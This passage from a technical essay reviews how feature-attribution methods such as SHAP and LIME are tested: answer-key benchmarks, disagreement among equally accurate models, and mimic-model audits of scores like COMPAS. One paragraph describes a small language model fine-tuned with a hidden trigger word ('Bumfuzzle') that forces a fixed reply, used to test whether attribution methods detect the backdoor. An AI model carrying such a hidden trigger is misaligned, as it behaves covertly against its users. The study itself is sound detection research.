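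Other benchmarks favour other methods. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes logistic regressions among its test models, and gradient methods score perfectly against their coefficients. This score is guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression's log-odds with respect to each input is that input's coefficient.

A fair answer key must define a contribution the same way the method does. For SHAP on a linear model, the key is the last column, and for a method that estimates slopes, it is the coefficients. Anyone ranking the two methods must first decide which question the user is asking.

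### Keys taken from the data

Some benchmarks train a model on data generated by a known rule and derive the correct explanation from that rule. This works only if the model learned the rule. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a model may instead predict very well from inputs that are only correlated with the ones in the rule. An explanation that named those inputs would be true of the model, but the benchmark would score it as wrong.

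They generate data in well-separated clusters, with independent inputs inside each, and choose separately for each cluster which inputs affect the outcome. They prove that any accurate model of such data must rely on the inputs chosen for each cluster. However, real credit or medical records look nothing like these data.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network performs one simple operation exactly. The idea comes from unit tests in software engineering, which each check one function. The table gives the mean squared error of several methods on three of these networks. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of the inputs, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from the reference to the case.

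| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME (plain linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

All four methods pass on the weighted sum, which is a linear model. On the other two networks, the answer key depends on the order in which the inputs are set to zero. Suppose the output is the salary for young applicants and three times the salary for old ones, and an old applicant has a salary of 2, so the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set salary to zero first, which removes the whole 6, and then age, which removes nothing, so their key is 6 for salary and 0 for age. If they had started with age, the key would have been 4 for age and 2 for salary. Shapley values average the two orders and give 4 for salary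 and 2 for age, so even exact Shapley values would have an error on this test.

The difference between the first two rows does not depend on the key. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantities against the same reference, so their errors would have been equal if both had been exact. Kernel SHAP's error was more than eight times as large on the cancelling inputs, so at least one of the two was a poor approximation, most likely Kernel SHAP.

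Tests like these are good at catching software faults. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network, should assign no attribution to inputs that have no effect on the predicted class, but a popular library's implementation gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero.

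They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In the most aggressively trained version, deleting one piece of text at a time assigned all of the credit to the trigger word. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. In a more gently trained version that kept more of the model's general ability, no method assigned the trigger word more than 8%.

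*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations of credit models built from explicit rules by using each explanation as a rule for predicting what the model would do. Explanations taken from the model's own rules never produced a false positive. LIME's explanations had false-positive rates of 19.78% on FICO data, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a third loan dataset.

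### From the interpretable model to the black box

If a method fails on an additive model, and the known correct explanation is a fair standard for judging it, an analyst has good reason not to trust the method on a black box. Carmichael and Scheirer draw this conclusion and point out that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions, involving more inputs, than the models they tested. The failure could still be specific to one dataset or setting. Carmichael and Scheirer mostly used the methods' default settings, and LIME's results in particular depend on choices such as the width of the neighbourhood.

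Success carries over much less well, because sampling error doesn't show up on additive models. In the loan example at the start, the loan's effect on the boosted trees' score was 0.2 in one order and 0.8 in the other, so a program that tried only one order would miss the correct 0.5 by 0.3. On an additive model, one order is enough. Kernel SHAP also gets exact results from a small sample when the model is additive, because it fits a linear formula to the sampled outputs. An analyst could therefore use far too few samples, pass the control with an error of zero, and get badly wrong attributions for the black box. Kernel SHAP's errors of 0.000 and 0.470 in *XAI-Units* fit this pattern.

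Performance also varies from one dataset to another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) evaluates SHAP and LIME without known correct explanations, using a rank-based measure of faithfulness on which random attributions score about zero. SHAP scored 0.626 and LIME 0.711 on California house prices, but they scored 0.290 and 0.313 on wine quality. The dataset affected the scores far more than the method did, so good results on a benchmark do not reliably predict results on an analyst's own data.

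A control with interactions would be a harder and more relevant test than an additive one. An explainable boosting machine with pair terms would work because its exact SHAP values can be computed from its lookup tables, but a black box may also use interactions among three or more inputs. If there are few inputs, the analyst can compute the black box's own SHAP values exactly. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, so with 1,000 reference cases one explanation takes about a million predictions, which is practical for most tabular models. With more inputs, the analyst can keep doubling the number of samples until the attributions stop changing. Both checks measure the approximation error on the black box itself, which an additive control cannot do. Neither check shows whether exact Shapley values are the right way to describe a model that combines its inputs.

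## Comparisons of equally accurate models

Two models can predict equally well in different ways, so a black box's SHAP values may not match an interpretable model's contributions, even if the SHAP values are exact. The more often faithful explanations of equally accurate models differ, the less a failed cross-check reveals.

Leo Breiman described the problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and many of the resulting regressions may fit almost as well as the best one while giving different accounts of which inputs matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied the whole set of such models. For a model class F, a measure of error L and a tolerance ε, the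 Rashomon set is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon\}$$

The choice of model class F matters as much as the tolerance. A Rashomon set of linear models contains no boosted trees, so agreement among its models is not direct evidence about a boosted-tree model.

### Five models on 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana's study of March 2026 measured how often attributions match across model classes. Its 24 datasets range from 208 to 45,211 cases and from 4 to 856 inputs, and cover medicine, credit, criminal justice and physics, among other fields. With five models and three random seeds per dataset, there were 360 trained models. For test cases on which all five models predicted the same label, Thackshanaramana compared the SHAP attributions of every pair of models, which gave 93,510 rank correlations, or 9,351 per pair. The averages were:

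| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs like XGBoost, while a random forest averages trees that it grows separately. Thackshanaramana reports an average of 0.676 between tree models and 0.415 between trees and logistic regression. The table's six entries for pairs of tree models average 0.660, not 0.676, but this is still higher than 0.415.

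Overall, 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5, and 18.0% were below 0.3. For trees paired with logistic regression, 55.6% were below 0.5, and the top three inputs differed in 87.6% of comparisons. Tree models also disagreed with one another fairly often. Pairs of tree models made up 60% of all comparisons, so the overall figure of 35.4% implies that roughly 22% of these pairs had correlations below 0.5.

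The results varied greatly between datasets. On a banknote dataset with four inputs, 12.3% of correlations were below 0.5, compared with 61.4% on a text dataset with 856 inputs. The choice of linear model made little difference. Six linear models had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.42 with trees.

The explanation method mattered more. On five of the datasets, LIME explanations had an average correlation of 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression. This gap of 0.078 was smaller than the 0.261 gap for SHAP on the full set. LIME fits a straight line to every model, which makes the models look more alike. In a further SHAP comparison that included neural networks, pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, slightly above the 0.525 for trees and linear models.

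If the SHAP values were accurate, faithful explanations of a tree model and a logistic regression reached a correlation of 0.5 about 44% of the time. This rate is close to the 40% assumed for different model classes in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

### The theorem

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem about why the gap exists. It defines the agreement gap as

$$\Delta = \rho_{\text{intra}} - \rho_{\text{inter}}$$

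where the first term is the expected correlation between two tree models that make the same predictions, and the second is the expected correlation between a tree model and a linear model that do. If the true relationship in the data contains an interaction, the theorem states that Δ stays above some positive constant however much data the models have, and that more interaction never makes it smaller.

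In the proof, two tree models both approach the true relationship with enough data, so their SHAP values converge. A linear model cannot represent the interaction, so its SHAP values remain different from theirs.

The two halves of the argument use "the same predictions" in different senses. According to the first half, if two models almost always give the same label, the averages used to compute their SHAP values must match too. That reasoning doesn't depend on the models being trees, so it would apply equally to a tree model and a linear model, and the gap would disappear. The second half is about scores, which can differ even when the labels match. If both halves used scores, the argument would be sound in outline, but it would show only that models that compute different functions can have different SHAP values.

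The gap can be nonzero even if the true relationship has no interactions, which contradicts another part of the theorem. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent and $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model gives $x_1$ a coefficient of zero and therefore an attribution of zero. An accurate tree model gives it an attribution of $x_1^2 - 1$, which is 8 when $x_1 = 3$.

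An additive model could follow that curve and would agree with the trees. The study did not include one, so its results for logistic regression may overstate how often a cross-check with an explainable boosting machine would fail.

### Checking the evidence

Thackshanaramana defines two models as equivalent if they give the same label to every case in a dataset. The experiment kept only the cases on which the models agreed, so the theorem's condition generally did not hold. Two models can give a person the same label but different scores, so some of the disagreement between their explanations probably reflects different assessments of the same person. Repeating the analysis on cases where the two models' log-odds are similar would show how much.

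Another possible cause is how the models encode inputs. On 200 cases from the Adult income dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top-three inputs 99.5% of the time. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that an auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two explanations.

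But XGBoost's three inputs all have several categories, while each of logistic regression's is either a number or has two values. The encoding for the regression may have split marital status into several columns with small entries, like employment type in the earlier example, or turned it into arbitrary number codes, which the regression could hardly use. Thackshanaramana does not report the encoding, so this explanation is only a possibility.

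The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central used identical data splits on 20 datasets. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons were below 0.5. The perfect correlation between retrained XGBoost models, described earlier, comes from this experiment. Those models were probably identical, because the seed has no effect under XGBoost's default settings.

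Pairs of logistic regressions also had a correlation of 1.000, for a similar reason. Bensmail (2025) notes in *EvoXplain* that a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large coefficients has only one best solution for a given dataset and penalty strength. Both controls therefore compared a model with a copy of itself and would have scored 1.000 however much retraining matters. Trees and logistic regression do disagree, but this experiment cannot show how their disagreement compares with that produced by ordinary retraining.

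The study's worked example also contains an error. It concerns a defendant in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, whom all five models label high-risk. Thackshanaramana lists five weights for each of two models. Each list adds up to 1, so it is reasonable to give any unlisted input a weight of zero:

| Input | XGBoost | Rank | Logistic regression | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
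| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Race | 0 | 6 | 0.05 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. Thackshanaramana gives 0.30 and presents the case as one of serious disagreement, but 0.66 is above the study's own threshold of 0.5. The main reason still differs between the models. It is prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

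The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The accuracies in the study's list of datasets average 0.90, but the most accurate of the five models averages only 0.827. This discrepancy and the incorrect averages are reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution, although the broad pattern held across all three seeds and in 23 of the 24 datasets.

### A score for stability

Thackshanaramana proposes using agreement between models to decide when to trust an explanation. For a case x and k models that predict the same label, the reliability score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

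$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x),\phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is model i's list of attributions. Thackshanaramana advises reporting an explanation if R is above 0.7 and flagging it as uncertain if R is below 0.5.

To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It did 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7, but only 34.1% when R was below 0.5, so the score predicts whether another model will give a similar explanation. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the score might do worse on other data.

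The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose the four tree models have correlations of 0.95 with one another and 0.40 with the logistic regression. The average over all ten pairs is 0.73, which counts as reliable. With only one tree model and the logistic regression, the score for the same case is 0.40.

More importantly, R measures stability, not faithfulness. Exact explanations of five models that work differently would get a low score, while a method that made the same mistake on all five would get a high one. A lender has to explain the model that made the decision, and that explanation is no less correct if four models the lender never used work differently.

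### Keeping only what every good model supports

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep a statement about attributions only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. First they check whether all the models put the case on the same side of the average prediction. Then they drop any input whose attribution is positive in some models and negative in others. Finally, they rank one input above another only if every model does.

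The loan applicant from the earlier comparison shows how this works. The black box and the additive model agreed on every sign, but they ranked late payments and debt ratio in opposite orders, and did the same with account age and income. If these were the only two good models, the result would be:

| Level | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Most important | Late payments and debt ratio, in no agreed order |
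| Next | Account age and income, in no agreed order |
| Least important | Loan size |

This is a partial order, meaning a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. It keeps eight of the ten possible comparisons and drops the two on which the models disagree.

Laberge and colleagues demonstrate the advantage of a partial order over an average with five neural networks trained on artificial data. The first two inputs play identical roles in the formula that generated the data and had the same value in the case they explained, so neither should rank above the other. Four networks ranked the second input higher, and one ranked the first higher. That one was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no good reason to disregard it. Averaging the attributions put the second input ahead, 4.65 to 3.90, while the partial order left the two unranked.

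With many models, checking each one would take too long. For additive models fitted by least squares, Laberge and colleagues derive an exact range for any attribution, or for the difference between two attributions:

$$\text{best model's value} \pm c\sqrt{\epsilon - L_{\text{best}}}$$

ε is the largest total error allowed, $L_{\text{best}}$ is the best model's error, and c depends on the data and the statement. Suppose the best model ranks one input above another by 3, and the square-root term is 2. The difference is then between 1 and 5 in every good model, so they all agree on the order. If the analyst allows four times as much extra error, the square-root term doubles to 4, the range becomes −1 to 7, and the good models no longer all agree on the order.

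In their main example with additive models, Laberge and colleagues predicted the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 inputs, allowing about 200 dollars of extra error. They explained the prediction for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars. In all the good models, poor materials and a small first floor mattered most. The lack of a garage lowered the price in the best model but had the opposite effect in some other good models, so the partial order leaves the garage out.

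That omission makes sense in an explanation of what determines house prices. But for a buyer who wants to know why the best model gave this estimate, the missing garage is truly part of the answer. The models can also all agree and still be wrong. For a house that sold for 466,000 dollars, the good models all predicted too low a price, from 350,000 to 415,000 dollars.

Laberge and colleagues first removed closely correlated inputs because they expected different models to use different inputs from each correlated group. Without this step, the rule would probably leave many more inputs unranked.

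### Retraining one kind of model

Before blaming a disagreement on the difference between model classes, an analyst needs to know how much one class disagrees with itself. Bensmail's method, EvoXplain, trains a model many times and sorts the resulting SHAP explanations into groups with a standard clustering algorithm. It then measures how evenly the training runs are spread among the groups:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j$$

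where $p_j$ is the share of runs in group j and k is the number of groups. With two groups, an even split gives 1 and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. In December 2025, Bensmail reported that random forests and even logistic regressions often fell into distinct groups on breast-cancer and COMPAS data, although all the models were accurate.

That version could have exaggerated the differences between runs, because it subtracted the average explanation from each run's explanation and then rescaled the remainder to a length of 1. Suppose two runs assign values of 0.500 and 0.502 to one input and agree on all the others. Subtracting the average leaves −0.001 and +0.001, which rescaling turns into −1 and +1, as far apart as possible.

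The result for logistic regression also needs careful interpretation, because a logistic regression has only one best solution for given settings. Bensmail later rewrote the study around gene data and now explicitly varies the penalty strength, fitting models with 100 different strengths to measurements of 1,000 genes. LIME's explanations of the strongly penalised models separate from those of the weakly penalised ones. This variation comes from the analyst's choice of penalty strength, not from chance.

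Averaging explanations from several models can produce an explanation that matches none of them. If half the models give a gene a score of +0.4 and the other half give it −0.4, the average is zero, as if no model had used the gene. The top of an averaged list can also combine genes that never appear together near the top of any one model's list.

Training a neural network involves several random steps. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three of them separately: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They trained 100 networks for each source and another 100 with all three varying, on three tabular and two image datasets, and repeated this at four batch sizes. They compared the top inputs for pairs of networks that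 predicted the same class.

On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between explanations most, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Changing only the data order or the dropout left the explanations more alike. An analyst who measures ordinary variation without changing the starting weights would therefore probably underestimate it on tabular data. On images, what was varied made less difference, but those networks also had a different design, so the experiments cannot show why.

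The number of good models is a poor guide to how much their explanations will differ. On tabular data, changing the starting weights left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than the other two sources did, but those networks differed more in their predictions and explanations. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in many of their predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least two of the good networks disagreed about the label for up to about half of the test images.

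### When explanations differ, does behaviour differ?

A mismatch between two explanations is most informative if the models also behave differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026) tests this directly. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change, even if the correct output isn't known.

The experiment used 85 candidate models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices and red-wine quality. Only models whose squared error was within 15% of the best were kept: 16 boosted-tree models for the houses, and 16 tree ensembles and 11 boosted-tree models for the wine. No linear model met this threshold, so a cross-check with a linear model on these data would break the requirement that the two models be about equally accurate. The candidates did not include an explainable boosting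 machine, so the experiment does not show whether one would have met the threshold.

The table shows how often the remaining models broke five expected rules on 50 test cases per dataset:

| Expected behaviour | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
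| If two models share a top input, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing an input with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

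The second and third rows are the most relevant to the cross-check. Models that shared a top input usually responded to it in the same direction. This only weakly supports treating agreement as evidence, because accurate models of house prices would mostly respond alike anyway.

When two models had different top inputs, they usually did not differ in behaviour as expected, and the result was close to what random attributions would give. The study suggests that many differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than the models.

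That conclusion may be too strong, because SHAP does not measure sensitivity to a small change. A loan applicant with exactly the average number of late payments gets a SHAP value of zero for late payments from a logistic regression, even if one more late payment would raise the risk more than a change in any other input. Exact SHAP values could therefore break most of these rules. The tests show that attributions poorly predict what happens when one input changes slightly, which is a narrower claim than unfaithfulness.

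LIME ranked the same input first across models far more often than SHAP did. On the wine data, it ranked the same input first for all 27 models in nearly every case. One input may dominate all the models, or LIME may hide their differences. Either way, an analyst who used LIME for a cross-check would see excellent agreement.

### Majority votes among explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, combines many explanations into one. Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses a language model to write an explanation of the data in plain language, use that explanation to make predictions, and then study the errors and revise the instructions for writing explanations. The system runs this loop with about 50 differently worded prompts and hides a random 20% of the inputs in each round. It then keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the final explanations.

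Li tested the system on artificial credit scores generated by a known formula. The system's explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the true importance of the four inputs, compared with 0.71 for SHAP applied to black boxes. Li calls this faithfulness, defined as closeness to the true relationship in the data. But a black box that has learned slightly different weights from those in the true formula should get slightly different SHAP values, so the 0.71 does not measure how well SHAP describes the black boxes.

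SHAP's overall rankings were also better than that figure suggests. Li reports average importances for the true formula and for five black boxes:

| | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multilayer network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
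| Credit use | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

All five rank inquiries first and credit history second. Two swap the last two inputs, whose true importances are almost equal. The rank correlations with the true ranking are 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.92. The 0.71 comes from ranking the inputs separately for each case, where near-ties may be more common.

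A majority vote is less strict than the unanimity that Laberge and colleagues require. In their five-network example, a majority vote would have ranked one of two identical inputs above the other. Li argues that using more explanations shrinks the range of cases where the combined explanation is wrong, but this requires their errors to be largely independent. Explanations from one language model probably share many errors. In Li's tests on bank customers, using more than 10 explanations barely changed accuracy, which was 0.918 with 10, 0.921 with 50 and 0.920 with 200.

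### Agreement as evidence about the data

Li distinguishes between claims about a fitted model, the sample, the wider population and the causes of the outcome. Li treats agreement across good models as evidence about the population. If an input matters in every good model, its importance is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Research on variable importance has developed this idea more fully.

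Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measure how much a model's error rises when the values of one input are scrambled, and find the smallest and largest increases among all the good models in a class. If the smallest increase is well above zero, every good model in that class relies on the input, and if the largest is near zero, none does.

In the duplicated-salary example, a good model can put any weight from 0 to 2 on the salary from the application form and the rest on the payroll figure. The range for each input therefore starts at zero, which might be misread as showing that salary doesn't matter. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin (2019) avoid this mistake in *Variable Importance Clouds* by plotting the importance of all the inputs together, with one point per model. The plot would show that whenever one salary figure matters less, the other matters more.

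All the good models of one dataset may still share a quirk of that sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Jon Donnelly and colleagues (2023) therefore resample the data many times, find the good models for each new sample and combine their importance scores. The result shows how importance varies across both models and samples, so it is much better evidence about the population than agreement between two models trained on the same cases.

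This research also shows how one could use evidence about the data to test an explanation of a black box. If every model that predicts as well as the black box must rely on late payments, then the black box must too, and an explanation that gave late payments no importance for any applicant would be wrong. The argument works only if the set of good models covers the black box's model class, and researchers can usually compute complete sets only for simpler classes. Agreement between one black box and one additive model does not show that every good model relies on late payments.

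An analyst can roughly test whether a black box uses late payments by retraining it without them. If accuracy clearly falls and other attempts to restore it fail, the original model almost certainly used late payments, either alone or in interaction with other inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the original model may have relied on late payments even though another input could replace them.

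## Audits that train a transparent copy of the black box

An interpretable model trained on past loans may rely on different inputs from the lender's black box, even if the two are equally accurate. An auditor can bring them closer by training the interpretable model on the black box's scores instead of the loans' outcomes. This is distillation, a technique first developed to turn a large, slow model into a small, fast one. The copy is called a mimic model, and the auditor reads its curves as an account of the black box. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) added a second interpretable model, the outcome model, trained on the actual outcomes. Differences between the mimic and outcome models should show where the black box's scores depart from those outcomes.

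The auditor needs only a table of cases with the black box's scores, the outcomes and some of the inputs. The auditor doesn't have to query the black box, and the cases can differ from its training data.

### Distill-and-Compare step by step

The auditor first checks that the score and the outcomes are on compatible scales, meaning that a straight line relates the score to the log-odds of the outcome. Some scores fail this check, such as a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The log-odds were almost flat for scores below 350 and then rose steeply. For this score and for LendingClub's loan ratings, Tan and colleagues fitted a rising curve that converts the score to log-odds, and trained the mimic on the converted scores. They assume that a sound score rises steadily with the risk, so any bend must come from later processing or a change in the population. If the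 bend is instead a fault in the score itself, the conversion hides it.

The mimic then minimises the average squared gap between its own output $\hat S$ and the score S over the T cases:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(S(x^t)-\hat S(x^t)\bigr)^2$$

The outcome model learns the yes-or-no outcomes, as a logistic regression would. The mimic and the outcome model use the same cases and inputs, and both are additive models built from short trees, a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine. For each input, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve $o_j$ from the mimic's curve $s_j$. If three late payments add 0.9 to the log-odds in the mimic and 0.6 in the outcome model, the difference of +0.3 suggests that the black box treats three late payments as riskier than they are.

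To find out whether such a difference is more than noise, Tan and colleagues retrain both models on many overlapping parts of the data and measure how much the curves vary. The 95% confidence interval is

$$s_j - o_j \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_j)+\mathrm{Var}(o_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,o_j)}$$

The covariance term accounts for sampling error that shifts both curves together. If each curve in the example has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.58 and just excludes zero. The separate intervals for the two curves, 0.70 to 1.10 and 0.40 to 0.80, still overlap, so overlap is weak evidence that two curves agree. Each interval for the difference covers only one value of an input, so on a long curve a few will exclude zero by chance.

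Using one model class for both models removes a common cause of disagreement, because the mimic and the outcome model can represent the same functions. But neither model can capture anything that an additive model cannot represent. For example, the earlier black box $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ has the additive mimic $x_1 + x_2$. If the true risk also follows $x_1 + x_2$, the audit would find no difference, even though the black box is badly wrong about many people. Adding pair terms would reveal this fault.

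### Two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly public. One was a formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. In a test on 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the mimic recovered these weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. This was an easy test because the formula is an additive model, like the mimic.

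The Chicago police had released 16 inputs for their score and stated that their model used only eight. The mimic, trained on all 16, gave weight to those eight and none to the rest. The outcome model also gave weight to the other eight, which included race and sex, because they help to predict shootings. An auditor who used the outcome model to explain the black box would have wrongly concluded that the score used race and sex. The mimic described the black box accurately, so its disagreement with the outcome model was not evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

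### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer keeps the model secret, so Tan and colleagues used records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida.

| Input | Mimic of COMPAS compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
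| Age 18 and 19 | Mimic gives low risk, outcome model gives the highest |
| Age over 70 | Different |
| Race | Mimic gives Black defendants more risk and white defendants less |
| Gender | Mimic gives women more risk and men less |

Some of the differences are based on few people. Only 3% of the sample were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues also found that very young age interacts strongly with gender, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. If COMPAS cannot represent those interactions, it may give all young defendants a low score to compensate.

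The difference on race is the most disputed. ProPublica (2016) ran a regression and found a racial gap in the scores that criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender did not explain. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the same data and found no predictive bias by race. Predictive bias usually means that people with the same score reoffend at different rates, whereas the mimic compares people with the same recorded history. People with similar records can get different scores even when there is no predictive bias, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may also be biased because of past discrimination against Black people.

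All of this assumes that the mimic describes COMPAS well. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of four kinds of copy:

| Score | Scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pair terms | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| LendingClub | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
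| Police stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of 2 points on a ten-point scale is large. If the ten COMPAS scores were equally common, the additive copy would leave 49% of their variance unexplained. More flexible copies did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. This suggests that the copies lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses.

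Tan and colleagues tested whether the black box uses an input missing from the audit data. If it does, and that input also helps to predict the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should both make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while no interval for the other three scores went above 0.03. The developer's formula for a separate COMPAS score, for violent reoffending, includes vocational education and past noncompliance, which court records may well lack.

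### Whether agreement on one input vouches for the others

Tan and colleagues argue that the match on prior offences raises confidence that the mimic is faithful to COMPAS, and that its differences on other inputs are therefore meaningful. This is partly right, because the curves for prior offences would probably not have matched if the mimic had been mostly noise or the scales had been incompatible. But an unrecorded input can distort one curve without affecting another, so the differences on other inputs could still be misleading.

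Suppose a score adds 0.3 for each prior offence and 0.5 for anyone who answers yes to a question that the audit data lack. Actual reoffending depends only on prior offences, at 0.3 each. The score ignores race, but 60% of one racial group and 20% of another answer yes, whatever their record. The models would then look like this:

| | Black box | Mimic | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prior offence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
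| Gap between the groups | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The unrecorded answer | 0.5 | Not available | Not available |

The agreement on prior offences is perfect, but the mimic gives weight to race, which the score does not use. The 0.2 is still worth reporting in an audit for discrimination, because members of the first group get higher scores than other people with the same record. However, it does not describe how the black box computes those scores. The missing-input test would not detect the problem, because the unrecorded answer does not predict reoffending, so the outcome model makes no extra errors without it.

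Even the models' match on prior offences can mislead. If an unrecorded input rises with prior offences and affects both the score and reoffending, both curves for prior offences will include its effect and match. The real audits offer little support for Tan and colleagues' claim. Chicago's mimic identified the right inputs but differed from the outcome model on half of them, and the COMPAS mimic matched the outcome model on prior offences but fit the scores poorly.

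Psychologists have compared human judges with reality in much the same way since the 1960s. Their lens model fits one linear regression to the truth and another to the judge's answers, using the same cues. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to language models and gives the equation that links the parts:

$$r = R_{\text{truth}}\,R_{\text{judge}}\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_{\text{truth}}^2)(1-R_{\text{judge}}^2)}$$

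Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. $R_{\text{truth}}$ and $R_{\text{judge}}$ measure how well the regressions fit the truth and the judge's answers. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors, so C is closely related to the missing-input test. A high G corresponds to agreement between a mimic and an outcome model. But if $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.7, G covers only the 49% of the variance in the judge's answers that the regression reproduces, and the other 51% could come from almost anything the judge does.

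### Copies of neural networks

When the auditor can train on every input the black box uses, copies do better. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, asked whether a copy describes the black box or merely the data. They generated 50,000 cases from a formula with no interactions, and an additive model trained directly on them had an error of only 0.02. Neural networks struggled with the same task:

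| | Network's error | Additive copy's error |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 |

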